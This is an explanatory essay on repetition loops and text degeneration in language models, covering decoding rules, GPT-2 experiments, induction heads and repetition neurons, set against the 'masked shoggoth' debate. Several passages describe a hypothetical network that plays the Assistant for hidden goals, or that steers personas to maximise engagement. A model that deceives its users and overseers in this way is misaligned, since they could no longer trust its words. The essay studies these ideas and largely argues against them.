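# What repetition loops and text degeneration reveal about the process underneath a model's persona

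## How a network produces a persona's words

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how a piece of text will continue. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these networks, and their users meet a character with a steady manner who answers questions and helps with tasks. Sometimes the character breaks down, and the output repeats one sentence until the software cuts it off, or drifts from a simple request into scraps of unrelated text. Text degeneration is output that turns repetitive, empty or incoherent even though the network is working as its developers trained it to. Repetition loops can be verbatim, repeating exactly the same sequence, or thematic, returning to the same content in different words.

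Some observers think these failures reveal something inhuman behind the character. *What is a shoggoth?*, an unsigned online explainer, cites repetitive loops as one example of a model showing its "alien" nature. Judging that interpretation requires knowing what the network computes, what other software does with the result, and where the character fits in.

### How text comes out of probabilities

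The network takes in a sequence of tokens, called the context, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the task as predicting which tokens would most likely follow if the sequence came from the public text on the internet.

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". The example network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A separate program, the sampler, then picks one token and adds it to the context, and the network runs again on the longer text. If the sampler picked "all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77 at the next step.

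The network receives its own earlier output in the same way as text that a person typed. Once a strange token is picked, it becomes part of the evidence about what sort of text this is and affects every later prediction. In this basic set-up, the weights (the numbers that training has set inside the network) stay fixed during generation, so only the context and the internal activity it causes change from one step to the next.

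The sampler needs a rule for picking the next token. Suppose only three tokens can follow "The ferry leaves at": "noon" with probability 0.6, "dawn" with 0.3 and "midnight" with 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it picks "noon" every time. The lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* present greedy decoding as an easily computed substitute for finding the most probable text as a whole, which would take too large a search. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V to the power T possible texts of length T. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable one, since the likeliest token now may lead only to unlikely continuations.

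Temperature changes the token probabilities before the sampler draws a token at random. The network outputs a score u for each token, and the token's probability at temperature t is exp(u/t) divided by the sum of that expression over all tokens. This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At t = 0.5, for example, squaring probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which are then divided by their sum, 0.46. High temperatures make the probabilities more even. Low temperatures favour the most likely token, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as t approaches zero.

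Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, drops unlikely tokens instead. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The sampler keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, then rescales those probabilities so that they add up to 1. With p = 0.8, "noon" alone falls short of the threshold, so the sampler also keeps "dawn", which brings the total to 0.9, and drops "midnight".

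| Rule | noon | dawn | midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Top-p with p = 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

Generation ends when the sampler picks an end token or when the text reaches a length limit, which Holtzman and colleagues set at 200 tokens in their experiments. If the end token never becomes likely, only the limit stops the output.

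### From a base model to the Assistant

A base model is a network that has learned only to predict text. Predicting human writing well takes more than grammar, because most writing is by people and about people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to track what each character believes and wants. The post uses the word "personas" for the characters that a network learns to model in this way. The predictor is the network itself, in its role of estimating how a text continues, whoever is speaking.

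A base model has no built-in tendency to answer questions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers get answers by placing the question inside a dialogue. The context begins with a description of a helpful assistant, sometimes followed by sample conversations (one early prompt contained fourteen). Then come a marker for the user's turn, the user's words, and a marker for the assistant's turn. The most likely continuation is then the reply such an assistant would give. The chat software hides the description and the markers, so the user sees only the exchange. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even a bare question about the capital of France reaches the network after a system prompt written by the developer.

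Post-training makes this arrangement dependable. Developers train the network further on example dialogues, then on human preferences and other rewards, adjusting its weights until it produces the kind of replies they want in the assistant's turn. The resulting persona, which appears by default in a chat, is the Assistant. The network still produces the Assistant's replies by continuing a document.

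Removing the chat format shows how much depends on it. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a fully post-trained network, the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat markers. It continued with lines of file metadata rather than a poem, as if the request were a text field in a Jupyter notebook, a file format programmers use to mix code and notes.

The character is also less settled than a human speaker. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chat system to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The system names an object that fits all its replies. If the person regenerates that last reply, the system will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Each reply narrowed the set of objects consistent with the conversation, but the system never chose one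 at the start. Shanahan and colleagues likewise describe the persona as a set of possible characters that the conversation narrows down. They add that a system that writes hidden notes can avoid this limit by recording an object at the start.

Everything the persona says goes back into the context, so the persona's words also affect what the network predicts next. Dumas, commenting on the work of Marks and colleagues, recalls stories generated by base models in which a character produces a magic book and says that whatever is written in it will shape the plot. The character writes in the book, and the story changes course because the writing is now part of the text from which the network predicts.

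### The persona selection model and its range of views

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus described a base model as a simulator and the characters in its output as things it simulates. *The persona selection model*, by Marks and colleagues, builds on this idea and proposes an account of what post-training does to such a simulator. In its formal statement, the base model has learned a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about who the Assistant might be, such as a helpful, rude or manipulative character. Each training example then counts as evidence. If the example shows the Assistant giving answer y to prompt x, the hypotheses under which that answer was likely gain weight and the others lose it. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of a hypothesis h is proportional to its old weight multiplied by P(y | x, h).

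This accounts for some odd side effects of training. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a network to use archaic names for birds, and its output then gave the number of US states as 38. Someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, so the training had made the network more likely to produce the words of such a speaker.

After post-training, there is still a distribution over versions of the Assistant, and chance and the conversation affect which one appears. Marks and colleagues attach several limits to the practical advice to predict a system's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do. They do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent character in every context, that the network always stays in character, or that it renders the character well. When a user's message consisted only of the word "prompt" in curly brackets,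 Claude Opus 4.5 replied with a long stretch of Python code, apparently because the message and the chat markers together looked like part of a program.

They also leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does, or whether some agency lies outside the persona. By agency they mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. They arrange the possible answers by how much agency the network itself would have.

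The masked shoggoth is at one end. Shoggoths are shapeless creatures in a story H. P. Lovecraft wrote in 1931. Their makers bred them as servants, and they rebelled. Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* traces the image's use in AI to a December 2022 drawing that shows GPT-3 as a bare monster and post-trained GPT-3 as the same monster holding up a small smiling mask. As a theory, the picture means that the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an actor who could choose to have Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors. Unlike the actor, the shoggoth has no human psychology. It could override the Assistant at any time, and it might stop playing the Assistant altogether in circumstances far from its training.

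The router view puts a much smaller mechanism in that place. If developers reward a network for keeping users engaged, it might learn to maintain several personas, keep estimating how bored the user is, and switch personas when the estimate gets too high. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas cared about it. The router is simpler than the personas it chooses from, its "goal" follows predictably from post-training, and it may work badly on unfamiliar inputs. It writes no text of its own, so the text at every point still belongs to some persona.

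The operating system view, at the far end, holds that the network is a neutral engine running a simulation and that the Assistant is a person inside it. On this view, any goals in the output are the Assistant's, and the engine has no more goals of its own than the laws of physics do. In the strict version, the network remains a pure predictor after post-training. A looser version allows small additions, such as a filter that removes certain content, as long as they don't amount to new agency.

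Marks and colleagues allow for other personas between the network and the Assistant. A second, human-like character might be playing the Assistant, or the network might be following a plot in which the Assistant will later misbehave, even though the Assistant doesn't intend to.

Another view, compatible with the operating system picture, concerns identity more than agency. Robert_AIZI (2023), in *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?*, compares the search for the network's true self to a shell game in which the swindler has palmed the ball, so none of the shells hides it. He suggests thinking of the network as "a giant pile of masks", some easier to reach than others, none of them the true one. Shanahan and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, that it is "role-play all the way down" and the base model has no authentic voice to uncover.

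A network's personas may not all have equal status. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes the Assistant as structurally distinct in both a post-trained network's internal representations and its behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) hypothesises that personas are stable regions in a space of possible characters, and that generation tends to settle towards these regions.

### Two meanings of "alien"

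The word "alien" has two meanings in this debate. A process is alien in mechanism if it works in ways unlike human thought, whether or not it has goals. It is alien in aims if it has goals that are neither human goals nor the persona's.

*What is a shoggoth?* mostly uses the first meaning, since it calls next-token prediction and a "very non-human structure" alien. In a passage that Willison (2025) posted on his weblog, the writer Colin Fraser moves from the first meaning towards the second. He describes a chat with Claude as a transcript that the user and "the Shoggoth" write together, with the Shoggoth supplying Claude's lines. He then calls the Shoggoth's motivations strange and opaque, though he doubts whether "motivations" is the right word.

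Shanahan and colleagues accept the first claim but reject the second. They stress that these systems are fundamentally inhuman, and they deny that the simulator has any agency, beliefs or goals, even simulated ones.

"Goal" is also ambiguous. A commenter on Robert_AIZI's post distinguishes a loose sense from a strict one. In the loose sense, a network has the goal of predicting text simply because its workings have that effect. In the strict sense, having a goal means holding an internal representation of some state of affairs, comparing it with what the network perceives, and acting on the difference. A thermostat set to 20°C comes closer to the strict sense than a river that reaches the sea. The claim that a network has alien aims is interesting only in the strict sense, because in the loose sense every trained predictor has a non-human goal, and nothing follows from that about what it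 might do.

### What each view leads one to expect when text fails

Marks and colleagues give the example of a story character who states that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may have had a purpose outside the story, such as sending readers a coded message. Only the third case would count against the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues attribute most of assistants' bizarre behaviour to the network's limited abilities, or to "bugs" in it that distort a character it is still simulating.

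Someone who believes in the masked shoggoth should expect at least some failures of the coded-message kind. If an agent is holding up the mask, the text that appears when the mask slips should favour certain outcomes, and the same ones when the failure starts from another prompt or persona. A believer can also allow that the shoggoth's own machinery sometimes breaks, and those failures would favour no particular outcome.

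On the router view, a failure is a bad selection of voice. The voice should change at a definite point, the text before and after the change should still sound like a persona, and the pattern of changes should reflect what post-training rewarded. Failures should be more common on unfamiliar inputs. Text with no recognizable voice, such as one word repeated for pages, would need a further cause.

The operating system view allows for two kinds of failure, neither of which serves a purpose. The predictor may stop producing the Assistant's words and continue with some other kind of document, as with the notebook metadata. Or the engine may have a fault, in which case the damage should follow from how the network is built. Either way, the failure should depend on the wording of the context, the decoding rule and the training text, not on whether the result is good or bad for anyone.

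If there are only personas, whatever replaces the Assistant's voice is another persona, no more the real one than the Assistant was, and different starting points should produce different characters and kinds of document. A breakdown could also be a role, because the training text includes novels and screenplays, some about machines that lose their minds, and a network that predicts such a story well will also produce the machine's ravings.

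## Why GPT-2 repeated itself when it chose the likeliest words

In February 2019 OpenAI published a news story about unicorns in the Andes, written by its new language model GPT-2. GPT-2 was a base model, with no post-training and no Assistant. OpenAI got its best samples by drawing each token with some randomness from among the likeliest candidates. The same year, in the paper that gave text degeneration its name, Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for the most probable text gave worse results than random sampling. This was a little odd, because one would expect a network that predicts text well to rate good text as the most probable.

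### The 2019 experiment

The researchers gave GPT-2 Large, a network with 762 million weights, the first 1 to 40 tokens of web documents it had not seen in training. They compared several ways of choosing the continuation, using 5,000 generated passages. One was beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial texts (the beam width), extends each one, and retains the extensions with the highest total probability. Beam search usually finds a more probable text than greedy decoding does.

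Given the opening of the unicorn story, beam search with a width of 32 produced a sentence about a study from the National Autonomous University of Mexico, then repeated the university's name over and over. Plain sampling from the same network produced text that turned the unicorns into Bolivian cattle and quoted a "Professor Chuperas Omwell". Given a prompt about whales stranded in Western Australia, beam search kept repeating that strandings had risen by more than 50 per cent in the past year.

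Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens occurring at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gives to the tokens. Low perplexity means the text is easy for the network to predict.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Average probability per token | Passages ending in repetition |
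|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.08 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.67 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 0.68 | 28.94% |
| 40 likeliest tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.29 | 8.86% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.04 | 0.22% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.08 | 0.36% |

Nearly three quarters of the greedy passages ended in a loop. The figure for beam search is lower partly because wider beams produce shorter texts. At widths of 64 and above, GPT-2 tended to stop right after the unicorn prompt, because ending the text there was the most probable continuation the search could find.

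Beam search can miss the most probable text, but a perfect search would have moved GPT-2's output further from human writing. GPT-2 gave the tokens in human passages an average probability of about 0.08, compared with 0.68 for the tokens in beam search's output. People seldom write several predictable words in a row. They often use less likely words, which carry more information. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious. They therefore doubted that larger networks trained on the same word-by-word objective would solve the problem.

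### The likeliest text and the typical text

Choosing the likeliest outcome at every step can produce repetition even when no language is involved. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If it is flipped 100 times, the most likely sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result of every flip. But the probability of that sequence is 0.6 to the power 100, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so in practice nobody will ever see it.

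One particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely than all heads. But there are roughly 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with that mix, and together they have a probability of about 8%. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) calculates that about 97% of outcomes have between 50 and 70 heads. A random draw lands among the mixed sequences because there are so many of them.

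These outcomes make up the typical set, a concept from information theory. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) defines a sequence of N independent draws as typical if its probability lies between 2 to the power −N(H + ε) and 2 to the power −N(H − ε), where H is the entropy of one draw in bits and ε is a small margin. For large enough N, the typical set holds at least 1 − ε of the total probability. The coin's entropy is about 0.97 bits, so a typical sequence has an average probability of about 0.51 per flip. The all-heads sequence has 0.6 per flip, which makes it too probable to be in the set.

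The GPT-2 figures follow the same pattern, with a probability per token of 0.08 for human text and 0.67 for greedy text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a sequence made of the likeliest choice at each step gains almost no advantage over many steps, so a random draw almost never produces the most probable text.

The coin comparison is imperfect because tokens, unlike coin flips, are not independent. *Locally Typical Sampling* also points out that a language model which can end its text breaks an assumption behind the formal result. More importantly, the comparison explains why the likeliest text is unusual, but not why it loops. All heads is repetitive only because heads is the likeliest result of every flip. In a text, the likeliest token changes with the context, so the likeliest passage might have been dull but varied.

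### How one repetition makes the next more likely

Holtzman and colleagues had noticed that the probability of a phrase rises each time it recurs, including phrases made of random words. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this self-reinforcement systematically, using a network of 750 million weights, about the size of GPT-2 Large, that they had trained on Wikipedia articles. Under greedy decoding, it wrote that a lunar crater "is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and then repeated the sentence until the text ended. The network can't simply have been imitating its training text, in which only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

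To measure the effect, the researchers wrote repetitions into the context and recorded the network's probabilities, instead of waiting for loops to occur. With the sentence "I love oranges", for example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeating each one up to 100 times.

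In all three collections, one earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. With further repetitions, the average probability kept climbing and then levelled off. Even the random strings, which no one would write, showed the rise. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network has learned a shortcut. When the recent words match an earlier passage, it predicts whatever came next in that passage. The usual explanation is that some attention heads copy in this way.

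Sentences that began with a higher probability became likelier faster as they were repeated, and their probability reached a higher ceiling. Greedy decoding is therefore prone to loops, because it writes sentences made of the most likely tokens, which reinforce themselves most strongly. Once a sentence has recurred, another copy is the most likely continuation, so greedy decoding repeats it again. Random sampling makes loops less likely because it produces less probable sentences to begin with and sometimes departs from the copy.

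### The arithmetic of being trapped

A sampler leaves a loop only if it picks a different token somewhere in the repeated sentence. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives the chance of completing one more copy as the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a ten-token sentence, that chance is about 90% if each token has a probability of 0.99, and about 99% if each has a probability of 0.999. This small difference per token has a large effect over a long output, assuming the probability has reached its ceiling and stays there.

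| Probability of each token | One more copy | Twenty more copies | Average number of further copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.004% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 13% | 9.5 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 82% | 99 |

These figures are for plain sampling, which always leaves some chance of escape, but top-p sampling can remove that chance. If p is 0.9 and the loop's next token has a probability of 0.95, that token reaches the threshold alone, so the sampler discards every alternative and is certain to choose it. When this happens at every position in the repeated sentence, the loop continues until the length limit, unless the probability of one of these tokens later falls below the threshold.

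Chen and Wang repeated the measurement of self-reinforcement on eleven open models trained to follow instructions, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, and extended it to 200 repetitions. The probabilities rose steeply over the first few copies and in most cases kept rising slowly. By the last ten copies, top-p sampling at 0.9 had locked between 71% and 100% of the test passages, depending on the model. Under plain sampling none locked, but some models were still unlikely to escape. After 200 copies, the median chance of leaving the loop during the next copy ranged from about 1 in 10 for Llama-3.2-3B to about 1 in 6,000 for Qwen3-8B.

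A sampler can exclude the unlikely tokens that would end a loop, but a loop can persist even when those tokens remain available. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured output such as tables and lists, using a temperature of 0.6 and no top-p cutoff. Of 360 outputs from each model, 53 from Qwen3-4B and 40 from Llama-3.1-8B looped until they reached the length limit. At temperature 1, the counts fell to 24 for Qwen and 0 for Llama.

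### The remedies and what they imply about the cause

Top-p sampling, the remedy of Holtzman and colleagues, brought repetition down from 73.66% to 0.36%, close to the human rate, so the decoding rule clearly matters. Top-p also deals with the incoherence of plain sampling, which arises because tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability that is often too high, and together they come up regularly. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has some real chance of coming next. But top-p doesn't change the network, which still gives loops too much probability. It only makes generation less likely to enter one.

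Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, argued that changing how words are chosen leaves the main fault in place. Their best evidence comes from the network's predictions on human-written text, where its own earlier output can't have caused the repetition. The network's top guess for the next word was a repeat from the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word. They blamed the standard training objective, which rewards probability given to the correct next word but depends little on which wrong words rank near the top.

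Unlikelihood training adds a second term to that objective. For each unwanted token c, it adds a loss of −log(1 − P(c)), which grows with the probability of c. In one version, the unwanted tokens are those already in the context, apart from the correct next one. In another, the network writes continuations, and the loss applies to tokens in repeated phrases. Combining the two reduced the share of duplicate four-word sequences under greedy decoding from 44.2% to 5.8%. With beam search, the combination gave 1.3%, compared with 0.6% in human text. The second version alone reduced GPT-2's share from 50.6% to 4.2%.

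This shows that training can suppress loops, but it's weaker evidence that the standard objective caused them, since a penalty on repetition would reduce repetition whatever its cause. Xu and colleagues also found that unlikelihood training left self-reinforcement in place. The network entered loops less often, but when they fed it repeated sentences, the probabilities still climbed.

Xu and colleagues' own method, DITTO, directly targets the rise in probability with each repetition. They fill the context with copies of a sentence and train the network to give each token a fixed fraction λ of the probability it had in the previous copy. With λ = 0.5, the probability should halve with each copy. After this training, it did fall with repetition. Under greedy decoding, duplicate sentences dropped from 14.5% to 2.85%, and the network became slightly better at predicting ordinary text (its perplexity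 fell from 25.68 to 24.33). Further training can therefore reverse self-reinforcement in the same architecture. Xu and colleagues leave open why ordinary training produces it.

A cruder remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. It can also damage legitimate repetition. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a strong penalty turned the stock refusal "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes DRY, a more selective penalty that grows with the length of the passage being copied. Chen and Wang found that DRY still lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. When a user asked for a text to be repeated word for word, the success rate fell from above 90% to about 10%.

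The difficulty seems to come from more than the design of the penalty. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that internal features which help cause endless repetition are also active when a model repeats something for good reason. Its developers had expected separate features for the two kinds of repetition. They decided not to suppress the shared features during training because they feared harming normal repetition.

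### Verbatim loops in 2025 and 2026

Larger models with better training data loop much less than GPT-2 did on ordinary prose. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes this improvement and says that severe looping then returned in models that write out long chains of reasoning. How often models loop today depends heavily on the task. Chen and Wang counted a loop when a span of four or more tokens occurred at least five times in a row and covered at least 60 tokens. With each developer's recommended settings or similar ones, prose prompts produced loops in 0% of outputs from Qwen3-4B and 7% from Llama-3.1-8B. For structured output, the rates were 21% and 16%, and three other models ranged from 1% to 34%.

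Larger models appear to loop less than smaller ones in the same family. On a mixed set of prompts, the 35-billion-weight Qwen3.6 model looped in 4.5% of outputs and the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model in 15.6%, though the two also differ in generation. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant relation between size and looping across a wider group of models. Its test set, LoopBench, contains tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division to many digits. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025, never looped on the study's two standard benchmarks but looped on about 5% to 7% of LoopBench tasks. One open reasoning model looped on 62% of them. So Holtzman and colleagues were too pessimistic about ordinary prose, but right that scale alone would not remove the problem.

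Developers still plan for loops. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that setting the temperature below 1.0 may cause looping. Liquid AI found repetitive loops in 10.2% of answers to hard mathematics and coding prompts from an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model. Its July 2026 post, *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, describes a method that reduced the rate to 1.4% by finding the token where a loop begins and training the model to favour other tokens at that position. The LFM2.5-2.6B model card nevertheless recommends a repetition penalty of 1.1.

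Other teams train models on whole outputs, using looping texts as examples to avoid. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, did this with models that transcribe scanned documents and cut the rate of degeneration by up to 87.6%. Their two finished models degenerate on 0.2% and 0.4% of the benchmark. Even low rates matter, because an output that runs to the length limit delays other requests, and in some cases a single one nearly doubled the computing time for a batch. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), such training helped reduce repetitive and similarly faulty outputs from 11.9% to 0.2%, but as a side effect, accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems at first fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. An extra stage of fine-tuning raised it to 92.7%.

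### Loops in a model with no Assistant

GPT-2 fell into repetition loops without having an Assistant persona that could break down. A network that predicts text, combined with a rule that favours likely tokens, is enough to produce them. So when a chat assistant falls into the same kind of loop, the loop alone is poor evidence of a hidden agent behind the persona.

The details also fit a fault in the predictor better than they fit a purpose. GPT-2 looped on a Mexican university in one passage and on stranded whales in another, each time taking its subject from the prompt. A different decoding rule removed most of the loops without changing the model's weights. Self-reinforcement also occurs with random strings, which express no view and serve no one's interests.

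Limited evidence suggests that this holds after post-training too. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, gave 17 networks only the last two tokens at each step and always chose the most likely next token. In eight of them, many random starting points led to the same token, which then repeated forever. In a companion study, adding nine tokens of context changed how a network behaved on this test, but training that made it much better at following instructions did not. Chat models normally have far more than two tokens of context, so the result may not carry over to real conversations.

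The loops support the claim that the process has an alien mechanism. A person who has written the same sentence five times has more reason to stop, but in these networks each copy makes the next one more probable. The loops are weaker evidence about the process's aims. A network could have goals and still have this fault, just as a person with plans can stutter, and studying a small base model from 2019 can't show what post-training adds to a much larger one. A chat assistant's loop would be evidence about aims only if it had a feature that copying and decoding don't already explain, such as the same message recurring from unrelated prompts.

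## The copying circuits that keep a loop going

The copying shortcut that Xu and colleagues proposed matches components that researchers had already found in two-layer networks and named induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to larger networks.

### How an induction head copies

The networks in this debate are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each token's position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that every layer adds to. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones. At each position, a head divides its attention among the tokens so far, and the tokens with the largest shares determine most of the information it carries there.

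Copying takes two heads in different layers. Olsson and colleagues give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which such a pair will tend to continue with "sat on the mat". If each word is one token, it works like this:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer records, at each position, which token came just before. The position of "sat" now holds the information that "cat" preceded it.
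2. An induction head in a later layer, working at the final "cat", gives most of its attention to positions whose record matches "cat". That picks out "sat".
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which means it raises the score of "sat" in the network's output.

If the sampler picks "sat", the same steps at the next position lead to "on", and so on through the sentence. After A B ... A, the circuit favours B, whatever the tokens are. Single-layer networks never develop this circuit, because the second head uses information that the first head wrote in an earlier layer. To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues feed a network the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row. In the second copy, they look for heads that attend to the token that came next in the first copy and raise its score.

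A match on one token is often ambiguous. In the example, both "cat" and "mat" have followed "the", ignoring capitals, but only "mat" has followed "on the". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 Small and found that one specialises in longer matches, completing "ABC ... AB" with "C".

The way attention is divided among tokens may also explain self-reinforcement. A token with match score s receives a share equal to exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all tokens. Suppose a text has 100 ordinary tokens followed by n copies of a ten-token sentence, and one matching token in each copy has 50 times the weight of any other token. The matching tokens then receive 50n/(100 + 59n) of the attention, which is 31% with one copy, 63% with five and 78% with twenty, and never exceeds 85%. Since the matching tokens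 are all the same word, all of that attention favours a single prediction.

The numbers are invented, but the curve rises steeply and then levels off, as it did in Xu and colleagues' measurements. Real heads are less tidy, partly because the first token of a text draws a disproportionate share of attention. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern an attention sink.

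### Where the heads come from and what they are good for

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. They wanted to explain in-context learning, the way a network predicts better as it gets more text to go on, with no change to its weights. Their measure compares the network's loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. (Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token.)

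Networks with more than one layer gained most of their in-context learning ability during a short period early in training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training curve has a visible bump there. A third change could have caused both, so the researchers altered the architecture to shift when induction heads could form, and the jump in in-context learning shifted with them. In small networks, switching off the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

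Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as causal for small networks but only correlational for large ones. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) notes that the initial evidence came from simplified networks of one to three layers. It compares induction heads with a rival explanation, function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in the prompt demonstrate.

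*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a model trained without any reward for predictions that copying could have got right. Its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's, and a variant's was 89% lower. The first model also did worse on most tasks that required finding the answer in the prompt. So networks learn to copy, at least in large part, because copying helps them predict ordinary text.

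### Neurons that respond to repetition

Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately. Its units are the model's neurons. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active during a loop. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four base models with 1.8 to 3 billion weights. For every neuron, they subtracted the average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began from the average over the 30 tokens after. They called the neurons with the largest increase repetition neurons.

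In Gemma-2B, the most responsive of the repetition neurons grew steadily more active as the repetition continued. In all four models, the last layer had the most repetition neurons, and the middle layers had a smaller peak.

Neurons that respond to repetition without causing it would show the same increase, so Hiraoka and Inui changed the activations to test whether the neurons cause loops. In 100 new texts per model, setting the repetition neurons to zero from the start of the loop cut the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Adding 1.0 to their activation made other texts loop. In one text about kitchen sink drains, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then began copying sentences from before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to promote copying from earlier text, and not just words that are easy to repeat.

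But pushing randomly chosen neurons in the same way also produced many loops, although fewer, so disturbing a network can be enough to make it repeat itself. Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30% of the problem to repetition neurons and leave the other 70% unexplained.

How closely repetition neurons align with induction heads varies between models. In Gemma-2B, both peak in some of the same layers, but the largest group of induction heads is in layer 14 of 18 and the largest group of repetition neurons is in layer 18. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, the two don't align strongly. This comparison only records where the components are, so it can't show whether one drives the other.

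### What it costs to switch the circuits off

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) switched off both components in Llama-3.1-8B. The model saw ten labelled sequences, such as "N Y N Y" with the label "Foo" and "N M Y C" with the label "Bar", and had to label a new one. Other tasks used different letter patterns or pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The researchers measured recall, the share of patterned sequences that the model labelled correctly.

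| Switched off | Fall in recall, percentage points | Effect on looping texts |
|---|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons, middle layers | 2 to 7 | Fewer loops |
| 250 repetition neurons, last layers | 38 to 68 | Up to 40% fewer |
| Top 3% of induction heads (31 of 1,024) | 53 to 77 | Sharp drop |
| These heads and the last-layer neurons together | Over 90 on three of five tasks | Not reported |

This is causal evidence that loops and learning from examples use some of the same components, and it comes from a much larger model than those in which Olsson and colleagues switched off heads. It is more convincing because Doan and colleagues chose the components without using the labelling tasks. They used looping texts to find the neurons and repeated random tokens to find the heads.

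The drop in recall probably overstates the damage to pattern recognition. With only two labels, a model that leans towards "Bar" will miss more patterned sequences and label more of the others correctly, and recall on the others did often rise. Switching off many heads also produced broken output, which would lower the scores whether or not the model could still recognise patterns.

Removing the top 3% of induction heads stopped many loops, but removing a larger share brought repetition back. Removing random heads also reduced repetition somewhat. Doan and colleagues conclude that heads are a poor target for precise control.

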